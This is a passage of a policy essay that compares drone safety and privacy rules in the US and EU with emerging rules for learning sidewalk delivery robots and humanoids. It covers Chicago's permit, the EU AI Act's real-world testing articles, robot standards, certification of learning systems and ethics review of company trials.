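The drone is therefore more likely to cause a fracture or a cut, while the robot is more likely to knock somebody over. The fall can do much more harm than the push. An adult whose centre of mass drops by 80 cm releases about 550 joules, twelve times the robot's kinetic energy. The robot's motors may also keep pushing after contact, which is more dangerous if there is a wall behind the person. The drone limits are precise, but they are based on the wrong injury for sidewalk robots. A regulator would need tests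 of how hard a push it takes to make people fall, including people who use walkers.

### European distances

The EU also sorts drones by weight and design, but it relies more on distance. These are the main limits for ordinary flights that need no individual authorisation:

| Drone | Near uninvolved people |
|---|---|
| Under 250 g | May fly over them, but never over an assembly |
| Class C1, generally under 900 g | The pilot must not expect to fly over them, and must move on quickly if it happens |
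| Class C2, under 4 kg | 30 m away horizontally, or 5 m in low-speed mode |
| Heavier classes | None within range of the flight |

EASA's *Flying Drones close to people* applies the last row to most home-built drones over 250 g as well. A manufacturer can also qualify a drone for class C1 by showing that it would transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head. That is over five times the American Category 2 limit, but C1 pilots, unlike Category 2 pilots, may not plan to fly over people.

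The FAA considered minimum distances in 2021 and rejected them. It argued that they would add no protection beyond the other rules, and those who wanted a minimum couldn't agree on one. The argument is reasonable if an impact would do little harm. But a minimum distance also protects people from being startled. It is also easier for a person on the ground to check, because she can judge five metres by eye but can't see how much energy an impact would transfer.

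A minimum distance of five metres from people would keep delivery robots off almost every sidewalk. Letting the distance shrink as the robot slows down is more useful, and it matches the robot's shorter stopping distance at lower speeds.

The EU's drone rules define an assembly as a gathering so dense that people can't move away. That definition would also work for robots on the ground. A bus queue against a wall might count as an assembly, while a much larger number of people spread across a park would not.

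Software affects which European rules apply in one case, autonomous operation, in which the pilot can't intervene. EASA allows this only outside the lightly regulated category to which these distances apply, so an operator who wanted a drone to explore autonomously would first need an authority to accept the safety measures.

### What a drone broadcasts about itself

Since 2024 the FAA has enforced a remote identification rule for nearly all the drones it registers. While flying, a drone must broadcast a serial number or temporary identifier, its position, height and speed, and the location of its pilot or take-off point. Many phones can pick up the signal with a free app.

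A woman who sees a drone above her street can therefore find out that it is 60 m up and that its pilot is standing behind the school, but she can't learn the pilot's name. The FAA's registration records link the drone's serial number to its owner, but the public can't search them by serial number. The FAA expects police to use the serial number to look up the make and model.

The signal also does not show whether the camera is on, where the video goes or whether a company will train anything on it. Thomas, the blind man who asked what drones were looking at, still could not find out from the signal.

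An angry neighbour might turn up at a hobbyist's home if the broadcast included names, which is a good reason to leave them out. That reason hardly applies to a delivery company, which could broadcast its name, the purpose of the flight and a phone number without exposing anyone.

### Over the garden fence

In *United States v. Causby* (1946), military aircraft flew so low over a North Carolina chicken farm that frightened chickens flew into the walls and died. The Supreme Court held that a landowner owns at least as much of the space above the ground as she can occupy or use. The Court didn't say how high that space extends, so a delivery drone descending to the house next door may pass through air whose ownership is unsettled.

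Some states have filled the gap. Nevada lets a landowner sue for trespass over drone flights below 250 feet, with several exceptions, but only if the operator has flown there before and she has told the operator that she objects. To tell the operator, she has to know who it is, and remote identification doesn't provide that information.

Owners of some other sites may get more help. FAA's *Designation restrict the operation of unmanned aircraft in close proximity* (2026), a rule proposed in May, would let owners of certain fixed facilities request flight restrictions. Congress had in mind places such as refineries and amusement parks. Householders would get no comparable process. Even the facility owners might gain little, because the standard restrictions wouldn't keep most drones out, according to Autonomy Global's *BREAKING Rulemaking Watch*.

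A legal flight can still invade somebody's privacy. The FAA considered privacy outside the scope of its 2016 drone rules and left it mainly to other law. California, for instance, lets people sue someone who knowingly enters the airspace over their land without permission to record private activity in an offensive way. That law probably wouldn't cover a delivery drone that films a family's lunch while crossing their garden, because the company didn't send it there to record them.

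Safety rules can work against privacy because they let the lightest drones fly closest to people, and a 249 g drone can carry an excellent camera. The EU partly corrects for this by making operators register even a very light drone if it has a sensor that can capture personal data, unless it is a toy. EU data protection law also applies to companies' recordings from the air just as it does to their recordings from the sidewalk.

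### Beyond the operator's sight

A company can't run a large delivery service if a pilot has to keep every drone in view. In the United States, flights beyond the operator's sight have depended on individual permissions. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI, counted more than 657 active waivers in mid-2025. New rules called Part 108 are supposed to replace this system.

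The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to finish the rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July. The final conditions may therefore differ from the proposed ones.

The proposal would allow flights over people but not over large open-air gatherings. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* gives concerts, sporting events and crowded parks as examples. The proposal doesn't define a gathering precisely, and AOPA, an association of private pilots, notes in *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* that a beach or picnic area could qualify, depending on how many people are there.

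Elsewhere, the conditions would depend on population density, in five categories from remote land to the centres of large cities. The law firm Pillsbury (2025) explains that an operator with a simple permit could fly over the three least dense categories. Flights over the two densest would require an operating certificate, which involves closer FAA oversight, a safety management system and a training programme.

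The limits on drones still in development are the most relevant to learning robots. According to a table in DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a company could deliver packages over Category 3 areas with up to 100 active drones, but could conduct test flights only over Category 1, the emptiest land. It could hold demonstrations in Category 2 areas, at least 500 feet from anyone not participating. The FAA wouldn't issue certificates for tests or demonstrations, so a company couldn't get permission to test over a city by accepting more oversight.

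In 2021 the FAA rejected limits based on population density as unnecessary, but it has since proposed them. The change makes sense because the new proposal covers different drones. A 55-pound delivery drone at the proposed top speed of 87 knots would have about 25,000 joules of kinetic energy. A collision with it could easily kill someone, so the operator has to make crashes rare and keep the number of people underneath small.

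Density is a crude measure of who is underneath a drone, though. The FAA would use population maps, which can't show that a school has just let out. Density also doesn't reflect how badly people would be hurt, so a nursing home in a thinly populated area would count only as a few people in a large space.

The public debate about Part 108 has largely concerned other aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) reports that more than half of about 3,100 comments discussed right of way between drones and crewed aircraft. It reopened the comment period on that subject and on how aircraft detect one another. Unlike pilots, people under a flight path usually have no association to write on their behalf.

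### What ground robots could borrow

A limit on how much harm a collision can do would suit learning robots particularly well. Each update to a robot's policy weakens the evidence from the miles it travelled before the update, but an impact test stays valid as long as the robot's weight, shape and top speed stay the same and something other than the policy enforces the speed limit, so the company could retrain its robots every night without repeating the test.

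The speed cap should drop as the street gets more crowded. A delivery robot might drive at 1.5 m/s on an empty block, slow down when people are near, and crawl or wait where they can't step aside. It could stop exploring well before it has to crawl or wait. These limits would have to depend on what the robot senses at the time, since an average density for the neighbourhood wouldn't reflect a lunchtime queue.

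Sidewalk law could also adopt the status of an uninvolved person. Everyone would have it by default, and nobody would lose it by failing to object. It would then be a legal requirement to try the 60 cm pass only on people who have signed up. Under the European conditions, those people would also have to know what the robot might do and be watching it.

The last condition would keep the company from learning how closely its robots can pass people who aren't paying attention. This is less of a problem for a drone developer, because a drone can learn a lot about wind by flying over an empty field. The robot company could ask hired walkers to act distracted. Its robots would learn less from them than from people who really were distracted, but an inattentive stranger is also least able to get out of the way when a close pass goes wrong.

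## Rules for robots on sidewalks and for real-world AI tests

In the United States, states and cities write the rules for sidewalk robots, and no agency regulates them nationally as the FAA does drones. These rules mostly treat the robots as a new kind of delivery service. The European Union requires consent under its scheme for testing AI among the public, but the scheme probably covers very few robots.

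### Chicago's experimental permit

Chicago lets Coco and Serve operate under a permit for businesses that fit no existing licence. According to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), the permit would last two years without renewal, and the city would set its terms and the zones where robots could go. McDevitt (2025) reported in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* that city code reserves such permits for businesses risky enough to need closer regulation than an ordinary licence provides. Coco's permit was due to expire in May 2025, but the Chicago City Council's *Summary of Reports of the Committee on License and Consumer Protection* (2025) lists an ordinance to renew it. A city spokesperson told McDevitt that Coco and the city needed more time to test whether the business was viable.

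The permit therefore treats the business as the experiment, even though the robots are also learning. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that each Coco robot has five always-on cameras, which add to the video that trains the company's navigation model. Coco also wants each remote operator to supervise more robots and step in only for harder decisions, according to Food On Demand's *Coco Delivery Bots Update Tech and Expand to Chicago*. As the robots learn, humans will supervise them less around pedestrians, and the company apparently won't need a new permit.

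The companies have to report injuries to the city. They told CBS News that their robots slow down near pedestrians and can't exceed 5 mph. At that speed the 40 kg delivery robot would have 100 joules of kinetic energy instead of 45. Two city departments review monthly reports from both companies, according to WBEZ, but in March 2026 the organiser of a petition against the robots was still asking the city to release its safety data. The petition had more than 2,350 signatures by December 2025, and its website had collected over 350 incident reports (Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025)). These incident reports can't be used to estimate an injury rate because people who seek out a petition are not a random sample.

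Whether people are consulted depends largely on where they live. Some city council members have surveyed their wards. In the 1st Ward, 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with allowing the robots, and the expansion there did not go ahead. Van de Poel would approve of giving residents this much influence, although a survey misses people who work in the ward or only pass through. Meanwhile, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* describes a December 2026 expansion into neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents.

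The most useful protection in the Chicago scheme is its expiry date. The pilot can't continue past May 2027 unless the council acts, so it is the companies, rather than residents who want the robots removed, who have to persuade the council.

### Other cities and states

San Francisco's supervisors took a much stricter approach in December 2017 and created permits that allowed only testing. Pennsylvania passed a more permissive state law in 2020 that allows fast, heavy machines to make ordinary deliveries.

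| Place | What the rules allow | Top speed on sidewalks | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | A temporary trial of a new business | 5 mph, according to the companies | Remote |
| San Francisco (2017) | Testing, with at most three robots per company and nine in the city | 3 mph | A person within 30 feet |
| Pennsylvania (2020) | Ordinary deliveries | 12 mph | Remote |

Pennsylvania allows a robot to weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo. At 12 mph, a robot of that weight would have about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, 80 times as much as the 40 kg robot. The state requires $100,000 of liability insurance, the same as Florida requires for far lighter robots. An Illinois bill from the 2023–24 session, *HB2902*, would have allowed 300 pounds and 10 mph, or about 1,400 joules, but also required each robot to carry an identifying number and a way to identify its operator. Lawmakers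 who set speed and weight limits separately may not notice how much energy the two allow together.

Los Angeles has a more flexible system. Under the *Personal Delivery Devices PDD Rules and Guidelines* from the city's transport department (LADOT), operators renew their permits every year, and the city can change the requirements as the technology and its own priorities change. At each renewal, the city could easily ask operators what their robots have learned to do differently since the last one.

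None of these schemes appears to separate a robot that experiments near people from one that repeats a tested policy. San Francisco comes closest, because it separated testing from commercial service, much as California's staged permits do for cars. But that distinction doesn't show whether a robot is learning, since it can test a fixed policy without learning anything and can learn during commercial service. The City of Detroit (2024) did disclose training, listing it among the uses of footage in a plan for robots that collect food waste. It also promised that each robot would have one remote operator monitoring it and, during the pilot, somebody following it in person.

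### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to treating a trial as research on people. Article 60 lets a company test certain high-risk AI systems outside the laboratory before it sells them, when they don't yet have to meet the requirements for a finished product. Mollen cites the Act as an example of a law that exempts real-world research from some regulation in order to promote innovation. In return, the company has to meet several conditions:

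- It submits a test plan to a national authority for approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, its silence counts as approval, unless national law rules that out.
- It finishes within six months, or within twelve if it explains to the authority why it needs longer.
- It gets informed consent from the "subjects" of the test.
- It gives appropriate protection to subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
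- Qualified people oversee the test.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Article 61 sets out what counts as consent. The company has to tell each subject what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, how to refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must record and date the consent and give the subject a copy. A subject can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or losing anything, and can ask the company to delete her data. After a serious incident, the company must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until it has.

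The condition about reversing decisions makes sense for software that screens loan applications, since a bank can reconsider a refusal, but it doesn't work for a robot that passes so close to an old man that he falls. For physical tests, lawmakers would need to limit the harm a decision can do before anyone has time to reverse it, as the drone rules do for impacts.

Article 57 offers another route by requiring every member state to set up or join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop AI systems under an authority's supervision. A sandbox can include real-world tests and isn't restricted to high-risk systems. The authorities check compliance with Article 60 but may waive its time limit and its condition about vulnerable subjects.

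### Whether a passer-by is a subject

The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in real-world testing, but it doesn't define participation. If participating means knowingly joining a test, the man with the shopping isn't a subject when a robot tries the 60 cm pass on him, so he has no right to be asked or to withdraw, and no special protection if he is frail. If participants include anyone on whom the company tests its system, he is a subject. A ten-week trial with 140,000 passes would then need dated consent from everyone the robot passed, which would make the trial impossible on an ordinary street.

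One part of Article 60 supports the broader reading. It allows law enforcement tests without consent if asking for consent would prevent the test, as long as the test has no negative effect on the subjects and their data are deleted afterwards. This exception would be largely pointless if people who didn't know about a test could never be subjects. The rules about copies and contact details support the narrower reading, because they are written for a company that deals with a known group of people. Lawmakers would also probably have said so openly if they had wanted to stop most tests in public places. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

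The most sensible reading is probably in between, and would depend on what the robot does to each person. Someone would be a subject of the test if the robot tried a closer pass on them, but not if it passed them in its usual way. Data protection law would still apply to video of the people it passed as usual. If the company tried close passes only on volunteers, it wouldn't have to collect signatures from thousands of passers-by.

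### Which robots the scheme reaches

Originally, Article 60 covered only systems used for purposes on the Act's high-risk list, which includes hiring, border control and identifying people by their faces. It could apply to a security robot that recognises faces, but it would not apply to a robot that only delivers lunch, however that robot behaves around pedestrians.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending Article 60 to AI in products such as machinery, which would have covered many more robots. But the amendments that Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements and left the Commission to add AI safety requirements under separate machinery law. Delivery robots and humanoids are machinery, so they probably remain outside Article 60 unless they also do something on the high-risk list. The amendments also gave member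 states until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, and postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. They don't appear to have changed the definition of a subject.

A real-world test is temporary and takes place before the product goes on sale, so the rules for such tests don't cover a humanoid that keeps learning in a customer's kitchen. That robot is already in ordinary use, so a visiting friend isn't a test subject under any reading of "subject".

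### Standards for robots near people

Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to show that a robot meets legal safety requirements. The main international standard for robots outside factories is ISO 13482, published in 2014, which covers personal care robots such as those that fetch things or carry people. It deals with harm to people, pets and property, and with hazards caused by a robot's own wrong decisions.

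*Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard covers snow, slopes and steps but not crowds or unspoken social norms. A robot that squeezes through a bus queue without touching anyone could therefore meet the standard. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally, and has started a separate series, ISO 4448, on robots in public places.

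Humanoids need their own standard because they can fall over. Cutting the power is a reasonable emergency stop for a four-wheeled robot, but it makes a two-legged one collapse. If the centre of mass of a 30 kg humanoid such as NEO drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 235 joules, five times the kinetic energy of the delivery robot at full speed. In 2025 an ISO working group began drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance actively. It is apparently still a draft, and it covers only industrial robots, so even the finished version won't specify how far a home robot should stay from a four-year-old.

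### When behaviour changes after certification

A certificate normally describes a product as it was when tested. Perlo and colleagues argue that existing robot rules are badly suited to machines that keep learning, because the learning undermines the usual methods of testing and assurance.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with this problem better than the 2014 standard. It requires manufacturers to consider people who share a space with a machine without working with it, such as bystanders. If software with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, an outside body must assess the machine before sale. Learning must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and the machine must be able to record its safety decisions.

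A company can probably avoid the outside assessment by keeping its safety filter fixed and letting only the driving policy learn. This is also good engineering, because an update to the policy then can't switch off the 80 cm minimum. But a policy that learns to drive faster past parked vans could still endanger people the filter doesn't detect.

The regulation also doesn't treat a change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned for it. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. These rules are reasonable because every update would otherwise need a new assessment, but how well they work depends on how precisely the manufacturer describes the planned changes. For example, an assessor can test the limit in "the robot may choose any passing distance above 80 cm", but "the robot may adjust its passing distance" would permit almost anything.

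van der Schoor and colleagues note another gap. The regulation requires human oversight without specifying when or how people should provide it, which matters for robots that work where no technical staff are present.

### Registration, reports and certification

Many proposals for filling these gaps would help bystanders even if the rules on consent stayed the same. In September 2025, MassRobotics, a robotics centre in Boston, hosted a workshop with officials, companies, planners and standards bodies. The workshop recommended registering and identifying robots, basic safety requirements, and common incident reports backed by limited "black box" data. The organisers stressed that people in public places have not opted in, and that robots should have to adapt to them.

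Registration would help someone find the owner of a robot that knocked over her bicycle, provided she could read its number. The register could also include whether each robot only records, supplies data for retraining, or experiments on the sidewalk. This would cost companies almost nothing, and a city would know for the first time how many of its sidewalk robots were experimenting.

Standard incident reports would let cities compare fleets, as long as companies also reported how many hours their robots operated and how many people they passed. The workshop took aviation as its model. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't punish them, so they have a reason to be honest. Robot companies could report near misses the same way. Injury reports should be public, however, because the people hurt are outside the company and may need to know whether its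 robots had hurt others before.

Perlo and colleagues go further and propose mandatory testing and certification. A certificate for a learning robot would have to cover what learning can't change, such as the robot's weight, speed cap and filter, and set limits on everything else. Certification would also have to include tests with people who don't make way for the robot. It would do little about privacy or blocked sidewalks unless the requirements covered them.

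### Ethics review for company trials

Certification can establish that a robot passing close to people is unlikely to injure them, but not whether the company should be trying this on strangers. Mollen argues that real-world research needs ethics guidelines and independent oversight, but that regulators can't simply copy existing norms such as individual consent and the right to withdraw.

A board for robot trials would therefore ask different questions from a medical board: whether the company could learn the same thing from simulation or hired pedestrians, whether people can easily take another route, who can stop the trial, and who will benefit from the results. The board could leave ordinary recording to privacy regulators and review only trials in which robots vary their behaviour near people who haven't volunteered, or in which a company releases a new policy mainly to see how the public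 reacts. Few companies are known to do either, so the board would have little work at first.

The company shouldn't choose its own ethics board. In 2009, US government investigators made up a surgical gel and submitted a fake study of it to three private ethics boards. Two rejected the study, but the third approved it. A city could keep companies from looking for a lenient board by assigning the reviewers and charging the company a fixed fee whatever they decided.

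The board would also need members who use the sidewalk, including disabled people. Such members are easy to leave out. Van der Schoor and colleagues held workshops on robots for Brussels, including one on citizens' needs, and the 40 participants were all civil servants (50%), people from industry (35%) or academics (15%).

### Cost, delay and weaker rules elsewhere

The cost of regulating delivery robots can stop the regulation, as it did in Miami-Dade County. A county committee approved rules for the robots in October 2026 (Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026)). Cabrera (2026), in *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*, described limits on speed, idling and where the robots could go. Commissioners then learned that the plan would cost more than its fees would raise, which county code forbids (Miami Today's *Cost barriers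 bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026)).

Suppose a programme with two inspectors and a database costs $400,000 a year. If 300 robots each make ten deliveries a day, a fee of about 37 cents a delivery would pay for it. With only 30 robots, the fee would have to be $3.65, which could put the companies out of business. Small fleets are therefore the hardest to regulate affordably, and also the most likely to be trying something new. Neighbouring cities could share one register and one team of inspectors, or a state could cover the cost until the fleets grew.

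Delay is a more serious objection for learning robots than for most products, because a board that took six weeks to approve every update would stop the learning altogether and hold up fixes for known dangers. Regulators can avoid this by approving limits on what the robot may learn instead of each thing it learns. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, can already approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, so changes within the plan need no new application. A delivery company could retrain its robots nightly under such a plan, but would have to reapply before going below 80 cm. The company should always be free to make a robot slower or more cautious immediately, as long as the robot doesn't end up blocking a curb ramp.

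Vague rules also cause delay. Van der Schoor and colleagues complain that permission to test robots too often depends on individual decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. In Belgium, for example, robot trials have relied on a 2018 decree that lets the transport minister grant temporary exemptions from the road code. A company might prefer a demanding rule that it can read in advance to relying on the goodwill of an official who may be replaced.

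Companies can take their tests to places with weaker rules, as developers of self-driving trucks have done by favouring Texas and Arizona over California. Strict rules in one city may therefore shift risk from its residents to people elsewhere, often in places with less power to object. This is a good reason for state or national minimum standards. MassRobotics also warns that without coordination, cities will end up with fragmented rules and with bans after accidents.

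Chicago could require any company that wants to deliver there by robot to disclose where its robots learned to drive, what they tried on people in those places, and whom they hurt. It could refuse a permit if the company had experimented on strangers without safeguards. Companies would then gain much less by moving trials to more permissive towns. A large city could do this without waiting for a national law, although a small town that badly wanted the deliveries might not dare to.
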